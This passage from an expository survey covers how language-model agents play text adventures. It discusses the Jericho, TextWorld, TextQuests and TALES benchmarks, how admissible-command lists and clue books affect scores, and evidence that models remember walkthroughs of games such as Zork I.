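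During play, the language model received the game's last two replies and the command between them, then proposed 30 commands. A second model, which learned from the game's points, estimated the value of each proposal and picked one. In the living room of Zork I, where a door is nailed shut and a large rug covers the floor, the proposals included "open case", "turn on lantern" and "move rug". The right choice is "move rug", which uncovers a trapdoor. A simpler version, based only on which words tend to follow each other, suggested "lock room" and "knock on door".

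Across 28 Jericho games, the system averaged 9.4%, against 5.6% for NAIL and 13.0% for an agent that chose from the list of valid commands. On eight of the games, it beat both agents that had used the list in training. Yao and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the list contains valid but pointless commands, such as "throw egg at sword", which a person would never type.

They also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

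| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system, 30 proposals | 9.4% |
| 10 proposals instead of 30 | 5.6% |
| No general training before the transcripts | 6.8% |
| Random choice among the 30 proposals | 1.8% |
| GPT-2 without the transcripts | No commands that a game could parse |

In Hausknecht and colleagues' study, the random choice scored no better than the simple random player. Knowing what people tend to type in a text adventure is therefore not enough, and an agent also has to judge which command is useful at that moment. The last row shows how little a general model of that period had learned about the form of a command.

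Agents now mostly write their commands as free text. A general model reads the game's whole history and writes one short phrase, without templates or a list of proposed commands, and often without special training. Its training data probably contained many transcripts of such games, so it already has the knowledge that Yao and colleagues had to add.

### Mistakes that current models make

Parsers accept most of the commands that current models write. Cui and colleagues compared two groups of five model configurations on all 54 Jericho games, with 100 commands per run. One group, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, answered directly. The other, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, reasoned at length before each command. The games returned parser errors for 9.7% of the direct group's commands and 6.9% of the reasoning group's.

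A run therefore loses about seven to ten of its 100 commands to parser errors. Hausknecht and colleagues had counted only valid commands towards their limit of 100, because their agents would otherwise hardly have left the starting point. Parser errors are now too rare to explain why models do badly at Jericho. Even the reasoning group failed to finish the game in 96.4% of its runs, and seven more commands would rarely have changed that. Agents waste more commands on actions that the game understands but that lead nowhere, including ones they have already tried.

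In *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (2025), Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen studied failed commands in a much simpler game, in which an agent delivers three household objects to the right places. Their program logs separately whether it could parse a command and whether it could then carry it out. A parsed command can still fail because, for example, the object is out of reach, the agent already has it, the agent's hands are full or the object is the wrong kind of thing.

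All 14 models sometimes tried to walk to rooms that weren't adjacent to the one they were in. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to go from a bedroom to the hallway, and the game printed "You can't go to a hallway from here." For the rest of the run, the model moved only between connected rooms. Weaker models often made this mistake many times in a single run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B both had a higher share of successful commands than o3-mini, but o3-mini solved the most tasks. An agent can issue many valid commands and still fail a task, for example by putting a plate on the wrong table.

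The prompt told models to begin each command with ">", and the program ended the run if they left it out. This was the most common reason for aborted runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, the two best models. Jordan and colleagues rank models by multiplying the share of tasks solved by the share of runs not aborted, which penalises an aborted run twice. o3-mini solved 73.4% of tasks and Claude 67.2%, but 14.1% of o3-mini's runs were aborted, compared with 7.0% of Claude's. Their final scores were 63.1 and 62.5, so the penalty for aborted runs nearly erased o3-mini's lead.

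### When a model writes the game's replies as well

The most damaging output error in *TALES* is the imagined transcript described in the first section, in which several Claude models write the game's replies as well as their own commands.

The extra text makes a poor command because parsers expect only a few words. In the transcripts that Yao and colleagues collected, fewer than one command in 200 was longer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). In Z-machine games, Inform 7's parser splits a line into at most 15 words. The model may also later act as if it is carrying a lamp it never picked up.

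Cui and colleagues found that these transcripts cut the average peak score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 38.9% to 5.3% on matched Jericho runs. With the error fixed, the model averages only 17.3% across all of Jericho, so the matched runs were probably on easier games than usual, and the drop may differ in size on the other games.

The harness could solve this problem by keeping only the first line of each response, but Cui and colleagues decided against it because repairing one model's output is the kind of special help their benchmark is meant to avoid. They instead supplied a tool, *submit_command*, which needs only one extra sentence in the prompt.

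This table breaks down by framework their comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with and without the tool, from five runs each way with all other settings the same:

| Framework | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| ALFWorld | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Jericho | 16.2 ± 1.2 | 17.8 ± 1.8 |
| All 122 tasks | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 61.2 ± 0.8 |

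The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. The overall difference of 0.8 points is no larger than the normal variation. The check covers only Opus 4.6, which could already stop after one command, so it can't show whether the tool helps the later models in some other way.

The fix also brings back a function call, which Cui and colleagues had hoped to avoid by choosing text adventures. The affected models had more trouble with plain language than with function calls. Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needs the tool and types its commands directly.

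## Lists of admissible commands as hints

A game's admissible commands are the ones it would accept and act on in its current state. A human player has to discover them by typing, but TextWorld, Jericho and some other frameworks can compute a list of them at every turn, and many experimenters pass that list to their agents. An agent with the list doesn't need to learn which wordings the parser accepts. It may also learn things about the game world that the text hasn't revealed.

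TextWorld and Jericho define the list slightly differently. Côté and colleagues include any command that TextWorld is certain to understand and that either changes the world or returns information about it. Jericho's "valid actions", which *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) describes as a similar concept under a different name, have to change the world. "Inventory" is therefore on TextWorld's list but not on Jericho's.

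### Computing the list

TextWorld builds the list of admissible commands from its facts and rules, without running any commands. It fills the blanks in each rule, as it did for the potato game.

Jericho can't do the same because its games are finished programs with no common set of rules to consult. Hausknecht and colleagues find the valid actions by trial and error:

```
saved  = save the game
things = names of objects the player might interact with
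valid  = empty list

for each action template:
    for each way of filling its blanks from things:
        enter the command in the game
        if the world has changed:
            add the command to valid
        restore saved
```

The object names come either from noun phrases in the game's text or from the world object tree, a structure in the game's memory that records where everything is. Each room in the tree contains the objects in it, and the player contains whatever they are carrying. Taking a lamp moves it in the tree from the room to the player, and Jericho detects the change.

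Zork I has 237 templates, so a single turn in a room with ten nameable objects could require up to 237 × 10 × 10 = 23,700 trial commands. The list therefore makes Jericho much slower to run (*Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, 2023).

Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start* calls the result a "best-guess list", and the list can miss useful commands in three ways. First, some games record a change only in a global variable, outside the object tree. For example, a game might use only a global variable to record that the player has told a guard the password, and Jericho would then leave that command off the list. Hausknecht and colleagues consider such cases rare.

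The lists more often omit commands that only give information. Early in Zork I, the player finds a leaflet in a mailbox. In a transcript that Hausknecht and colleagues published, the list for an agent holding the leaflet includes commands to put it down or return it to the mailbox, but not to read it, because reading doesn't move anything. An agent restricted to the list would miss every clue in a note or book.

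Finally, the list omits any object that the search for names misses. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces Jericho's search for noun phrases with a lookup in the game's dictionary, which can also miss objects. The game still tests every candidate command, so commands that do nothing stay off the list.

The listed commands can also be oddly worded. In Zork I's living room, a sword "of great antiquity" hangs above a trophy case, and the list includes "take antiquity".

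### What a list can give away

The lighthouse game shows how much an agent can learn from the list alone. These are the commands that would change the world at four points in the game:

| Situation | Commands on the list | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Shed, at the start | north | It can't do anything with the locker yet. |
| Lamp Room | take key, south | The key is portable, and south is the only exit. |
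| Boat Shed, carrying the key | unlock locker with key, drop key, north | The key fits the locker. |
| Boat Shed, carrying the key and the match | strike match, drop match, drop key, put match in locker, put key in locker, close locker, north | It can strike the match here. |

In the third situation, the list saves an agent from having to remember that the locker was locked and guess that the key might open it, as a player without the list would. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) make the same point in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* with the command "unlock box", which reveals that there is a locked box when it appears on a list.

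In the fourth situation, the list doesn't help the agent avoid the fatal mistake. "Strike match" is on the list because it changes the world, but the list doesn't show that the command would waste the only match.

In Zork I, the list can point to a hidden object. The description of the living room mentions the rug but not the trapdoor under it. The list in Hausknecht and colleagues' transcript includes "push rug", and Jericho lists only commands that it has tried and found to change something. An agent therefore has a good reason to push the rug even if it hasn't thought to look underneath. Once it does, the next list includes "open cover", which opens the trapdoor. The list after that includes "down" for the first time, and going down earns 25 points.

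The same transcript shows that a command on the list can be deadly. The agent reaches the cellar in complete darkness, and the game warns that a monster called a grue is likely to eat it. The list contains seven directions, including southeast and northwest. After the agent turns on its lantern, the only directions left are north and south. The others were probably listed because walking in the dark can get the player eaten, which changes the world. The list also includes "jump" at the edge of a nearby chasm.

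### How agents use the list

The classic method is to score every command on the list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) developed it for choice-based games, which print a menu of options at each turn instead of taking typed text. The paper's agent is called the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN).

One neural network turns the description of the situation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each option. The agent multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results. The total, Q(s, a), is its estimate of the future reward from choosing option a in situation s. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate towards

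r + γ × (the highest Q among the options in the next situation),

where r is the reward it just received and γ is the discount factor. Because the network reads the text of each option, it can handle menus of any length and options it has never seen.

He et al. tested the agent on two games, *Saving John* and *Machine of Death*, which offer at most four and nine options per turn, respectively. In one scene of *Machine of Death*, people in the street look up in terror and run. The trained agent scored "Look up" at 16.6 and ignoring the alarm at −21.5. Its average final reward in this game was 11.2, compared with 5.2 for the best alternative design. Eight human players averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once experienced.

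Hausknecht and colleagues applied the same idea to Jericho, with the computed list in place of the menu. Their agent picks a command at random, with a probability that rises steeply with its score:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / (the sum of exp(Q) over all the commands on the list)

At the start of Zork I, the scores of their trained agent give these probabilities:

| Command | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
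| open mailbox | 15.78 | 82% |
| west | 13.64 | 10% |
| north | 12.94 | 5% |
| south | 12.68 | 4% |

This is the list-based agent from the earlier sections.

Experimenters can put the list in a language model's prompt. The ALFWorld prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) contains the task, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation and the admissible commands. The model reasons step by step and then picks one command. In the Jericho prompt of *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for language-model agents, the agent sees the list only if it enters a special command, "check valid actions".

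A fixed set of options also makes it easier to adjust a model's choices from outside. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, number the candidate commands, so that the model can answer with a single number. They then read off how strongly the model favours each number and add a correction based on what happened in earlier plays:

new preference = old preference + β × (how much better this command did than average)

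Here β sets the weight of past experience. The model's own parameters never change. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the researchers prompt it to rate each command from 0 to 100.

The list can also help during training, as it did for the template agent in the previous section. Many current projects keep the list in the prompt throughout reinforcement learning, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization* does.

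### High scores without the meaning of the words

An agent that picks commands from a list can do well without understanding them. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht showed this by removing parts of the text from the input of a DRRN agent on 12 Jericho games. They trained the agent separately on each game for 100,000 steps, always gave it the list of valid actions, and averaged the results of three runs.

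| Version | Average score at the end of training | Highest score seen |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 38% |
| Room name only, plus the list | 12% | 35% |
| All text replaced by random numbers | 25% | 39% |
| Full text, plus an extra prediction task | 23% | 40% |

The agent that saw only the room name and the list of admissible commands reached nearly as high a best score as the agent that saw the full text. It was much worse at repeating its good runs, probably because one room name covers many different situations. In Zork I, for example, the trapdoor in the "Living Room" could be hidden, closed or open.

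The third version removed all meaning from the text by converting every description and command into a fixed set of random numbers. The same text always produced the same numbers, but two texts that differed by one word produced unrelated ones. The agent nevertheless had the highest average score at the end of training and did worse than the full-text agent on only one game, Zork I. On Pentari it scored 51.9 out of 70, almost double the full-text agent's 26.5.

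Yao and colleagues explain this as memorisation. Each agent played the same game repeatedly with the same random events, and the list reduced its options at each turn to a handful, so it could learn which code had led to points after which other code. When the researchers changed the random events between plays, all the versions they tested averaged about 17%, and the agent with random numbers still did about as well as the one given the actual text. That check used only one run per game.

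The paraphrase test by He and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Two people reworded the options in *Machine of Death*, and the trained agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5. An agent working from random codes would probably have failed this test, because any change in wording gives it an unfamiliar code. The two results are compatible because a scoring network can learn some of what the words mean, but can also score well in a game it has trained on without doing so.

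The meaning of the text mattered more when the agent faced something new. The fourth version had to identify which command caused a change by comparing the descriptions before and after it. In Zork I, its highest score averaged 87 points over three runs, and no run of any other version got past 55. In Zork III, an agent that reused its text-reading networks reached about 1 point out of 7 after 10,000 steps, while agents that started from scratch reached about 0.4 after 100,000.

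All of these agents were small networks that practised a single game. A general language model playing a game once can't memorise it through practice, although it may remember a walkthrough from its training data. For such models, the useful question is how much the list raises the score.

### How much the list helps a language model

Cui and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on TextWorld's cooking games. Without extra training, they gave the model the kinds of help that other projects put in their prompts. Those projects include Intelligent Go-Explore (IGE), a method for exploring games, and verl-agent, a framework for training agents with reinforcement learning.

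| Prompt style | Command templates | Rules of the game | Admissible commands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TALES* | No | No | No | 18% |
| *BALROG* | Yes | Yes | No | 28% |
| IGE | Yes | Yes | No | 28% |
| *AgentBoard* | Yes | No | No | 32% |
| verl-agent | No | No | Yes | 39% |

The templates are the command forms a player could see by typing "help". The rules are facts such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen". The list of admissible commands more than doubled the score, and the templates alone raised it by more than three-quarters. Adding the rules lowered the score by four points, but this is probably noise, since the test has only ten games and each counts for ten points of the average.

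Qwen3-8B is a small model, with 8 billion parameters. The best current models score 100% on these games without help, so the list can't raise their scores. The test shows how the list can help a model that struggles with the game.

Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning under three conditions: no help, the text of the "help" command in the prompt, or the admissible commands in the prompt. They used four frameworks, leaving out Jericho because the model already had little success in the easier ScienceWorld, and averaged three runs. The results varied widely:

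| Framework | With the help text | With the admissible commands |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Improved | No similar improvement |
| TextWorldExpress | No change | Very large gain |
| ALFWorld | Improved | Very large gain |
| ScienceWorld | Improved | Worse |

Across the experiment, the extra information raised success rates by up to 60%.

The gains came in games where the main obstacle is wording commands correctly. TextWorldExpress has a strict parser and an uninformative "help" command, so only the list shows the model what to type. In ALFWorld, the list makes up for the unhelpful error messages, and an agent can safely try anything on it because there are no dead states. Cui and colleagues saw little or no learning during training in TextWorldExpress, which suggests that the gain there came directly from having the list in the prompt.

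In TextWorld, the list includes commands that look harmless but lose the game. In the potato game, for example, the recipe calls for a diced, roasted potato. Once the player is holding the potato and the knife, the list includes dicing and roasting, but also slicing, chopping, frying and eating the potato raw. Most of these commands make the recipe impossible, so an agent still has to read the cookbook and remember it.

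This result does not necessarily conflict with the prompt test, in which the list doubled the TextWorld score. The training experiment measured success rates, while the prompt test probably counted points. The list could easily help an agent earn points for picking up the potato and the knife without stopping it from ruining the meal.

ScienceWorld also has fatal commands, and its lists can become extremely long. In one transcript that Cui and colleagues published, a kitchen contains 24 things besides the agent. If a single template, such as "move _ to _", accepted any two of them in any order, it would add 24 × 23 = 552 commands to the list. Most would be pointless, and the model would have to read them all at every turn. Training with the list in ScienceWorld took about 54 hours on average, compared with 22 hours for either of the other conditions.

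Cui and colleagues conclude that agents should not be trained with the list because they come to rely on it and don't generalise. Their evidence, the uneven pattern of gains, is only indirect. Taking the list away from a trained agent, or giving it an incorrect one, would be a stronger test.

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tests six open models that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld. It shows that a fixed search routine can solve ALFWorld if it learns whether the object it needs is in each place it searches, and that the list of admissible commands supplies this information without any other text. For example, "take mug 1 from cabinet 2" can be on the list only if the mug is in that cabinet. The tests included decoys in the list and actions that went wrong. The trained agents used both the list and the game's replies, but mostly ignored messages that a command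 had failed.

These agents may have failed partly because their training never included false lists or actions that go wrong. Each agent also played each game only once. Still, a high success rate on ALFWorld when given the list of admissible commands is weak evidence that an agent responds to what happens in the game.

### Cheating or a fair interface?

Cui and colleagues object to the list on two grounds. First, it contains what they call privileged information, which a player cannot get from inside the game. They distinguish this from domain information, such as the command forms, which a player could find by experimenting or typing "help". They would leave both out of the prompt, but regard the help text as the more natural kind of guidance. Second, hints like the list make games so much easier that weak models seem to approach the strongest ones, which defeats the purpose of a benchmark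 meant to tell models apart.

Yao and colleagues object instead that the list removes much of the need to understand language, which was the reason for using text adventures. They recommend that researchers drop the list or test agents on games they haven't trained on.

Choosing from a menu is, however, an established way to play. According to He and colleagues, the share of choice-based and hypertext games in an archive of interactive fiction rose from 8% in 2010 to 62% in 2014. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) repeats an argument that any parser-based game can be turned into a choice-based one by listing every command the parser accepts. On this view, the list changes only how the player enters a command.

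That argument doesn't justify the lists that agents receive. A menu of everything Zork I's parser accepts would have millions of entries, most of them useless. Jericho's list at the start of the game has four. Jericho finds those four by trying commands and undoing them, which a player without a save file can't do. An author who writes a menu also decides what to reveal, and probably wouldn't include "push rug" if the trapdoor were supposed to be a secret.

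A better defence of the list is that researchers often want to study one difficulty at a time. Côté and colleagues offer it so that experimenters can study planning or memory without the problem of producing language. The list was also practical in 2019, because an agent learning from scratch would otherwise have spent nearly all its time typing nonsense.

Giving agents the list is easier to justify in TextWorld than in Jericho. TextWorld's rules mostly concern objects the player can already see and reach, so its list mainly provides the right wording. It also reveals which key fits which lock, but the player can already tell that from their matching colours. Jericho's list reveals which actions work before the player has tried them.

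Whether the list is fair therefore depends on what a researcher wants to show. It is reasonable in a study of how agents choose between known options, but not in a test of whether an agent can discover how an unfamiliar world works, because the list reveals some of what the agent is supposed to discover. Both sides want researchers to disclose its use. Hausknecht and colleagues, who built the list into Jericho, call it a "handicap" and ask researchers to report when they use it. Cui and colleagues say they mainly want better documentation of such help, not a limit on it.

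### Comparing scores from different benchmarks

The prompt test shows why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. Qwen3-8B could score 39% on TextWorld with verl-agent's prompt and 28% with *BALROG*'s, so a similar gap between two papers' results may not mean that one model is better.

The effect of the list on scores varies by framework and by model, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it. The list produced very large gains in ALFWorld but lowered scores in ScienceWorld, and a model that already scores 100% gains nothing.

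Descriptions such as "without the list" are also too vague, because the prompt may still give the forms that commands take. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests ALFWorld agents with and without the admissible commands, but its "no-list" prompt still includes eleven command forms, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)". Cui and colleagues would count these forms as domain information, and their prompt in *TALES* leaves them out, so an agent's scores under the two prompts are not comparable.

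The studies also differ in history length and step limits. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization* shows the model only its most recent observations and actions, while Cui and colleagues keep a longer history of up to 50 steps in their training experiment. Hausknecht and colleagues don't count rejected commands toward the step limit.

Hausknecht and colleagues list five kinds of help that a paper using Jericho should report:

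- fixing the random events so that every play is the same;
- saving and reloading the game;
- using the game's own templates and vocabulary;
- reading the world object tree;
- detecting changes in the world to find valid actions.

Their own list-based agent used several of these. For example, at every turn it saved the game, entered "look" and "inventory" to get more information, and then reloaded, so these commands used none of its steps. A language model in *TALES* has to use two of its 100 steps to get the same information.

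## Manuals, clue books and remembered walkthroughs

A list of admissible commands shows an agent what it can type. Other kinds of help concern what to do, such as where to look for a key or why a match is worth saving. Text adventure players in the 1980s could consult a manual, a clue book or a complete walkthrough, and experimenters can put any of these in an agent's prompt. A language model may also have been trained on them, in which case it has this help even if the experimenters didn't provide it.

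### Clue books and walkthroughs

Infocom sold hint booklets called InvisiClues for its games. Each booklet listed questions that a stuck player might have, with answers in invisible ink that players revealed one line at a time with a special pen. The answers to each question went from vague to explicit, so players could stop once they had enough help to continue on their own.

Zork I, for example, has a dam with a control panel. The first hint on how to operate the panel is only that the player can turn the bolt. The second is that this takes the wrench, and the third is that the player has to activate the panel, which lights up a green bubble. A separate question about the bubble covers how to activate the panel, which involves buttons in the Maintenance Room. Other hints save the player wasted effort. In Wishbringer, the last hint about a locked gate is that the player can't unlock it and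 should leave by a different one.

A clue book for the lighthouse game might look like this:

| Question | First hint | Second hint | Third hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I open the locker? | It needs a key. | The key isn't in the Boat Shed. | The key is on the sill in the Lamp Room. |
| What is the match for? | There is only one, so don't waste it. | Something in the Lamp Room needs a flame. | Light the lamp with it. |

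The walkthrough for the same game is a list of seven commands. The player has nothing to work out, but each command depends on all the earlier ones having succeeded. A player who is in the wrong room or has already taken the match can't just type the next line. The clue book's advice depends much less on earlier moves, so an agent that had read it would have known at turn 7 to keep the match, however it had got there. It would still have had to notice which question applied, plan a route and find words that the parser accepts.

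### How TextQuests tests clues

The largest test of clue books is the benchmark in Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), created by Long Phan, Mantas Mazeika, Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks. It uses 25 Infocom games, including the three Zork games, Trinity and The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy. One game can take a person more than 30 hours. Each model plays every game once with the full InvisiClues text in its prompt and once without, for up to 500 commands each time. The harness keeps the entire history in the prompt, which can grow past 100,000 tokens.

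Infocom's games came with documents and small objects known as feelies, and some puzzles can't be solved without the information in them. TextQuests therefore supplies the text of the feelies in runs with and without clues. Its prompt also gives the name of the game and the maximum score.

The harness saves the game after every command. An agent can return to any earlier point by typing "restore" and the step number, so a dead state doesn't have to ruin a run. Among the models the designers tried, autosave helped the stronger ones more. After 500 commands, the gain was more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for Grok 3 Mini.

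TextQuests mainly measures progress by checkpoints that its designers marked in each game, all of which a player has to reach to finish. A progress of 100% means that the agent finished the game. The games' own points are a less direct measure because Infocom also awarded them for exploration and cleverness, and a player can finish Moonmist or The Witness without collecting them all. The progress figures are therefore not directly comparable with the normalised scores in *TALES*.

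The benchmark also tracks harmful actions in the games. Harm increased for 15 of the 22 models when they had clues, perhaps because agents that get further have more opportunities to do harm.

### How much clues help

This table gives the average progress, in percent, of ten of the 22 models after 500 commands:

| Model | Without clues | With clues | Games finished with clues (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
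| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 |

No model finished any game without clues. Across all 22 models, the clues roughly doubled average progress, from 18.9% to 36.7%.

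Stronger models gained far more from clues. The seven that did best with clues each improved by 29 to 38 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 3.5 improved by about one. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout widened from 33 points to more than 63. Cui and colleagues worry that lists of admissible commands can have the opposite effect, making weak models look nearly as good as strong ones. An agent can pick a command from a list with little planning, but to use a clue it has to connect the clue to its own position and then carry out a plan that may take dozens of commands.

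These scores are from mid-2025, and the leading models have changed since. GPT-6 Astra, playing without clues, feelies or saved games, averaged about 51% of the available points in 500 commands on the 17 of these 25 games that are also in Jericho. Points and progress are different measures, but the figure suggests that a current model without help still falls well short of finishing most of these games.

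### Why a model with the answers still fails

Even with every hint in its prompt, GPT-5 left 20 of the 25 games unfinished. The step limit explains only a little of this. When the designers gave five of the models 800 commands, progress with clues rose by 1.4 to 3.9 points. The limit is also long enough for a player who knows the solution. According to Cui and colleagues, following published walkthroughs earns every point within 500 commands in all of the 17 games that the two benchmarks share except Trinity. Some of those walkthroughs leave little room for mistakes, though, such as the one for Spellbreaker, which needs more than 400 commands.

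Clue books are hard for agents to use partly because they are organised by puzzle. To open the dam in Zork I, an agent has to combine hints from two questions, find the wrench, the panel and the Maintenance Room, and reach them in a workable order. The hints about the panel give no directions. The booklet is designed to reveal hints gradually, and this is also lost when the whole text goes into the prompt, because the agent sees answers to puzzles it won't meet for 300 commands alongside the one it needs now.

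The larger difficulty is that clues describe the game, not the current run. A hint that the wrench turns the bolt doesn't help an agent that wrongly believes it is carrying the wrench. Hugging Face reports that some agents believed they had picked up things they hadn't, or couldn't retrace their steps down a cliff in Wishbringer. As the history grew, agents became more likely to repeat old commands than to form new plans.

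### A manual for Zork I

A manual contains much less than a clue book. It explains the commands and the aim of the game and gives some general advice. In *Playing With AI*, Berry Gerrits tested whether this information helps chatbots play Zork I.

One prompt told the model only that it was playing Zork, should reply with nothing but a command, could say "I give up" if it was completely stuck, and must not restart. The other added a summary based on the original manual. The summary covered movement, fighting and talking to characters, warned about the thief and the grues, and explained that the player scores by putting treasures in a trophy case. It also included the opening moves, which are to open the mailbox and read the leaflet.

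Gerrits tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, some with more than one thinking setting. Each combination of model and prompt had five runs of up to 500 commands. The paper reports 40 runs in total, although the six configurations it lists would make 60.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points. On average, the models scored less than 10% of the maximum. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference.

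The manual probably didn't help because the models already knew most of what was in it. Zork I is one of the best-known text adventures, and its commands follow the conventions of the genre. The "help" text had really helped only the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In TextQuests, puzzle solutions added about 30 points for strong models of 2025, whereas Gerrits detected no benefit from giving slightly newer models the rules of the game. Gerrits acknowledges that five runs per setting are too few to rule out a small benefit. The models could also consult their previous chats, so the runs weren't fully independent.

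Other results on Zork I support the finding about thinking. In *TALES*, o3 averaged 14.4% of the points in 100 commands at low reasoning effort, 15.5% at medium and 13.3% at high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.2% with thinking and 13.5% without. But TextQuests, which covers many more games, found that models using more reasoning generally did better, up to a point. Extra thinking may therefore matter less in Zork I than elsewhere.

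In the transcripts, models knew the aim of the game but lost track of how to achieve it. ChatGPT went back several times to open a mailbox it had already emptied. In one run, Claude dropped its lantern to mark a spot in a maze and later walked into a dark area without a light. In another, it put down its treasures to climb a chimney and arrived at the trophy case with nothing to put in it. It went back through the trapdoor, which shut behind it. It could have carried other items up the chimney but never did.

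Gerrits concluded that larger models or more training data probably wouldn't remove these limitations. Later scores contradict that view. In the runs that Cui and colleagues published in December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 collected every point in Zork I within 500 commands in all five attempts. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it solved the puzzles or remembered the solutions.

### Evidence that models remember the games

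People have been posting walkthroughs of Infocom games online for decades, and the text of the clue books is easy to find too. A model trained on them effectively starts with hints, even if its prompt contains none.

Cui and colleagues found one sign of this in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the agent's sword began to glow blue in Zork I, the model took the glow as a warning of something from "Zork lore (like a grue)", though the game had not yet mentioned grues. The model added that its lantern should protect it.

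This shows that the model was trained on text about Zork, but not that it had learned how to win. Many people who have never played the game have heard of grues, its most famous feature. The guess was also probably wrong, because the sword's glow warns of enemies such as the troll.

GPT-6 Astra provided stronger evidence when its reasoning summary at the first step of Zork I included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". A model may be wrong about what it remembers, so this would mean little by itself, but GPT-6 Astra went on to average 85.7% of the points in 500 commands. Cui and colleagues say that the strongest models certainly have substantial prior knowledge of these games and earn part of their Jericho scores by carrying out remembered plans.

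A low score doesn't show that a model has no memory of a game's solution. Gerrits suggests that the poor results on Zork I point to little or no contamination, meaning test material that has leaked into training data. But in one transcript from the same study, Claude remarks that the maze in Zork I has a specific solution, just before it proposes to explore the maze by dropping objects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew about grues, but with thinking turned on and 1,000 commands, it earned only 15.3% of the points, about half of what the standard walkthrough earns in its first 100 commands. These models may have remembered too little of the solution to use it, or been unable to follow what they remembered.

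This also affects how to read the TextQuests scores. Even the runs without clues contain hints, because the prompt names a famous game whose solution may be in the training data. Adding the clues still doubled progress, so whatever the 2025 models remembered helped them much less than the same kind of information in the prompt.

Models can also score low on famous games. Sorcerer and Spellbreaker are Infocom games with published walkthroughs that fit within 500 commands. GPT-6 Astra scored 10.0% and 11.7% on them, the same scores Claude Opus 5 got in 100 commands. Hundreds of extra commands didn't raise the scores, so a single obstacle seems more likely than a gradual loss of direction. One possible cause is that *TALES*, unlike TextQuests, doesn't supply the feelies. The models may also remember these games less well than Zork I.

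### Returning to a remembered plan

If older models also knew something about these games, memory alone can't explain why the newest ones score so much higher. Cui and colleagues suggest that the main difference is "something akin to planning recovery". Earlier models would start a remembered sequence, but after a death, a reset or some other surprise, they would end up repeating unproductive commands. GPT-6 Astra recovers and follows the sequence to its end.

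The ability to adapt matters because an agent can rarely follow a walkthrough exactly. Fights in Zork I depend partly on chance, so one that took two blows in the published solution may take five, or kill the player. An agent that has lost its place needs to work out which steps it has completed, what it is still carrying and where to rejoin the plan. It may also need to do things no walkthrough covers, such as recovering an object it dropped when it died. Playing this way therefore takes real skill, even if the solutions come from memory.

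The evidence for the explanation is still limited and comes mainly from reading transcripts. Cui and colleagues also count how often each model repeats a failed command or tries to use something that isn't there. GPT-6 Astra made 7.1 such mistakes per game in its first 100 commands on Jericho, compared with between 7.7 and 11.6 for the ten best models on the full suite. That improvement is small compared with the difference in results. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2 mistakes, more than some older models, but had the perfect record on Zork I.

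The *TALES* software could support a direct experiment, because it can replay a recorded run and then hand control to the model at the run's final step. Researchers currently use this feature to extend runs, but they could also use it to start several models from the same difficult position, such as just after a death halfway through Zork I, and count how many return to a winning route.

### Separating memory from discovery

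The simplest way to reduce the role of memory is to choose a game that few people have written about. Cui and colleagues did this by having GPT-6 Astra play Break-In, a game outside their suite, with built-in hints turned off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop, and the player has found a red hat. At step 177, the model connected the two in its reasoning because cockerels have red combs. It put on the hat at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel inspected the player's head and let the player into the coop.

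This is good evidence of discovery, because the model stated the idea 54 commands before the game confirmed it, and gave a reason for it. A memorised solution would normally come without that delay. But this is one puzzle in one run, so it is weak evidence of how often the model has such ideas. A little-documented game may also still appear in the training data. Obscure games become less obscure over time, because published transcripts of such experiments can become part of the next model's training data.

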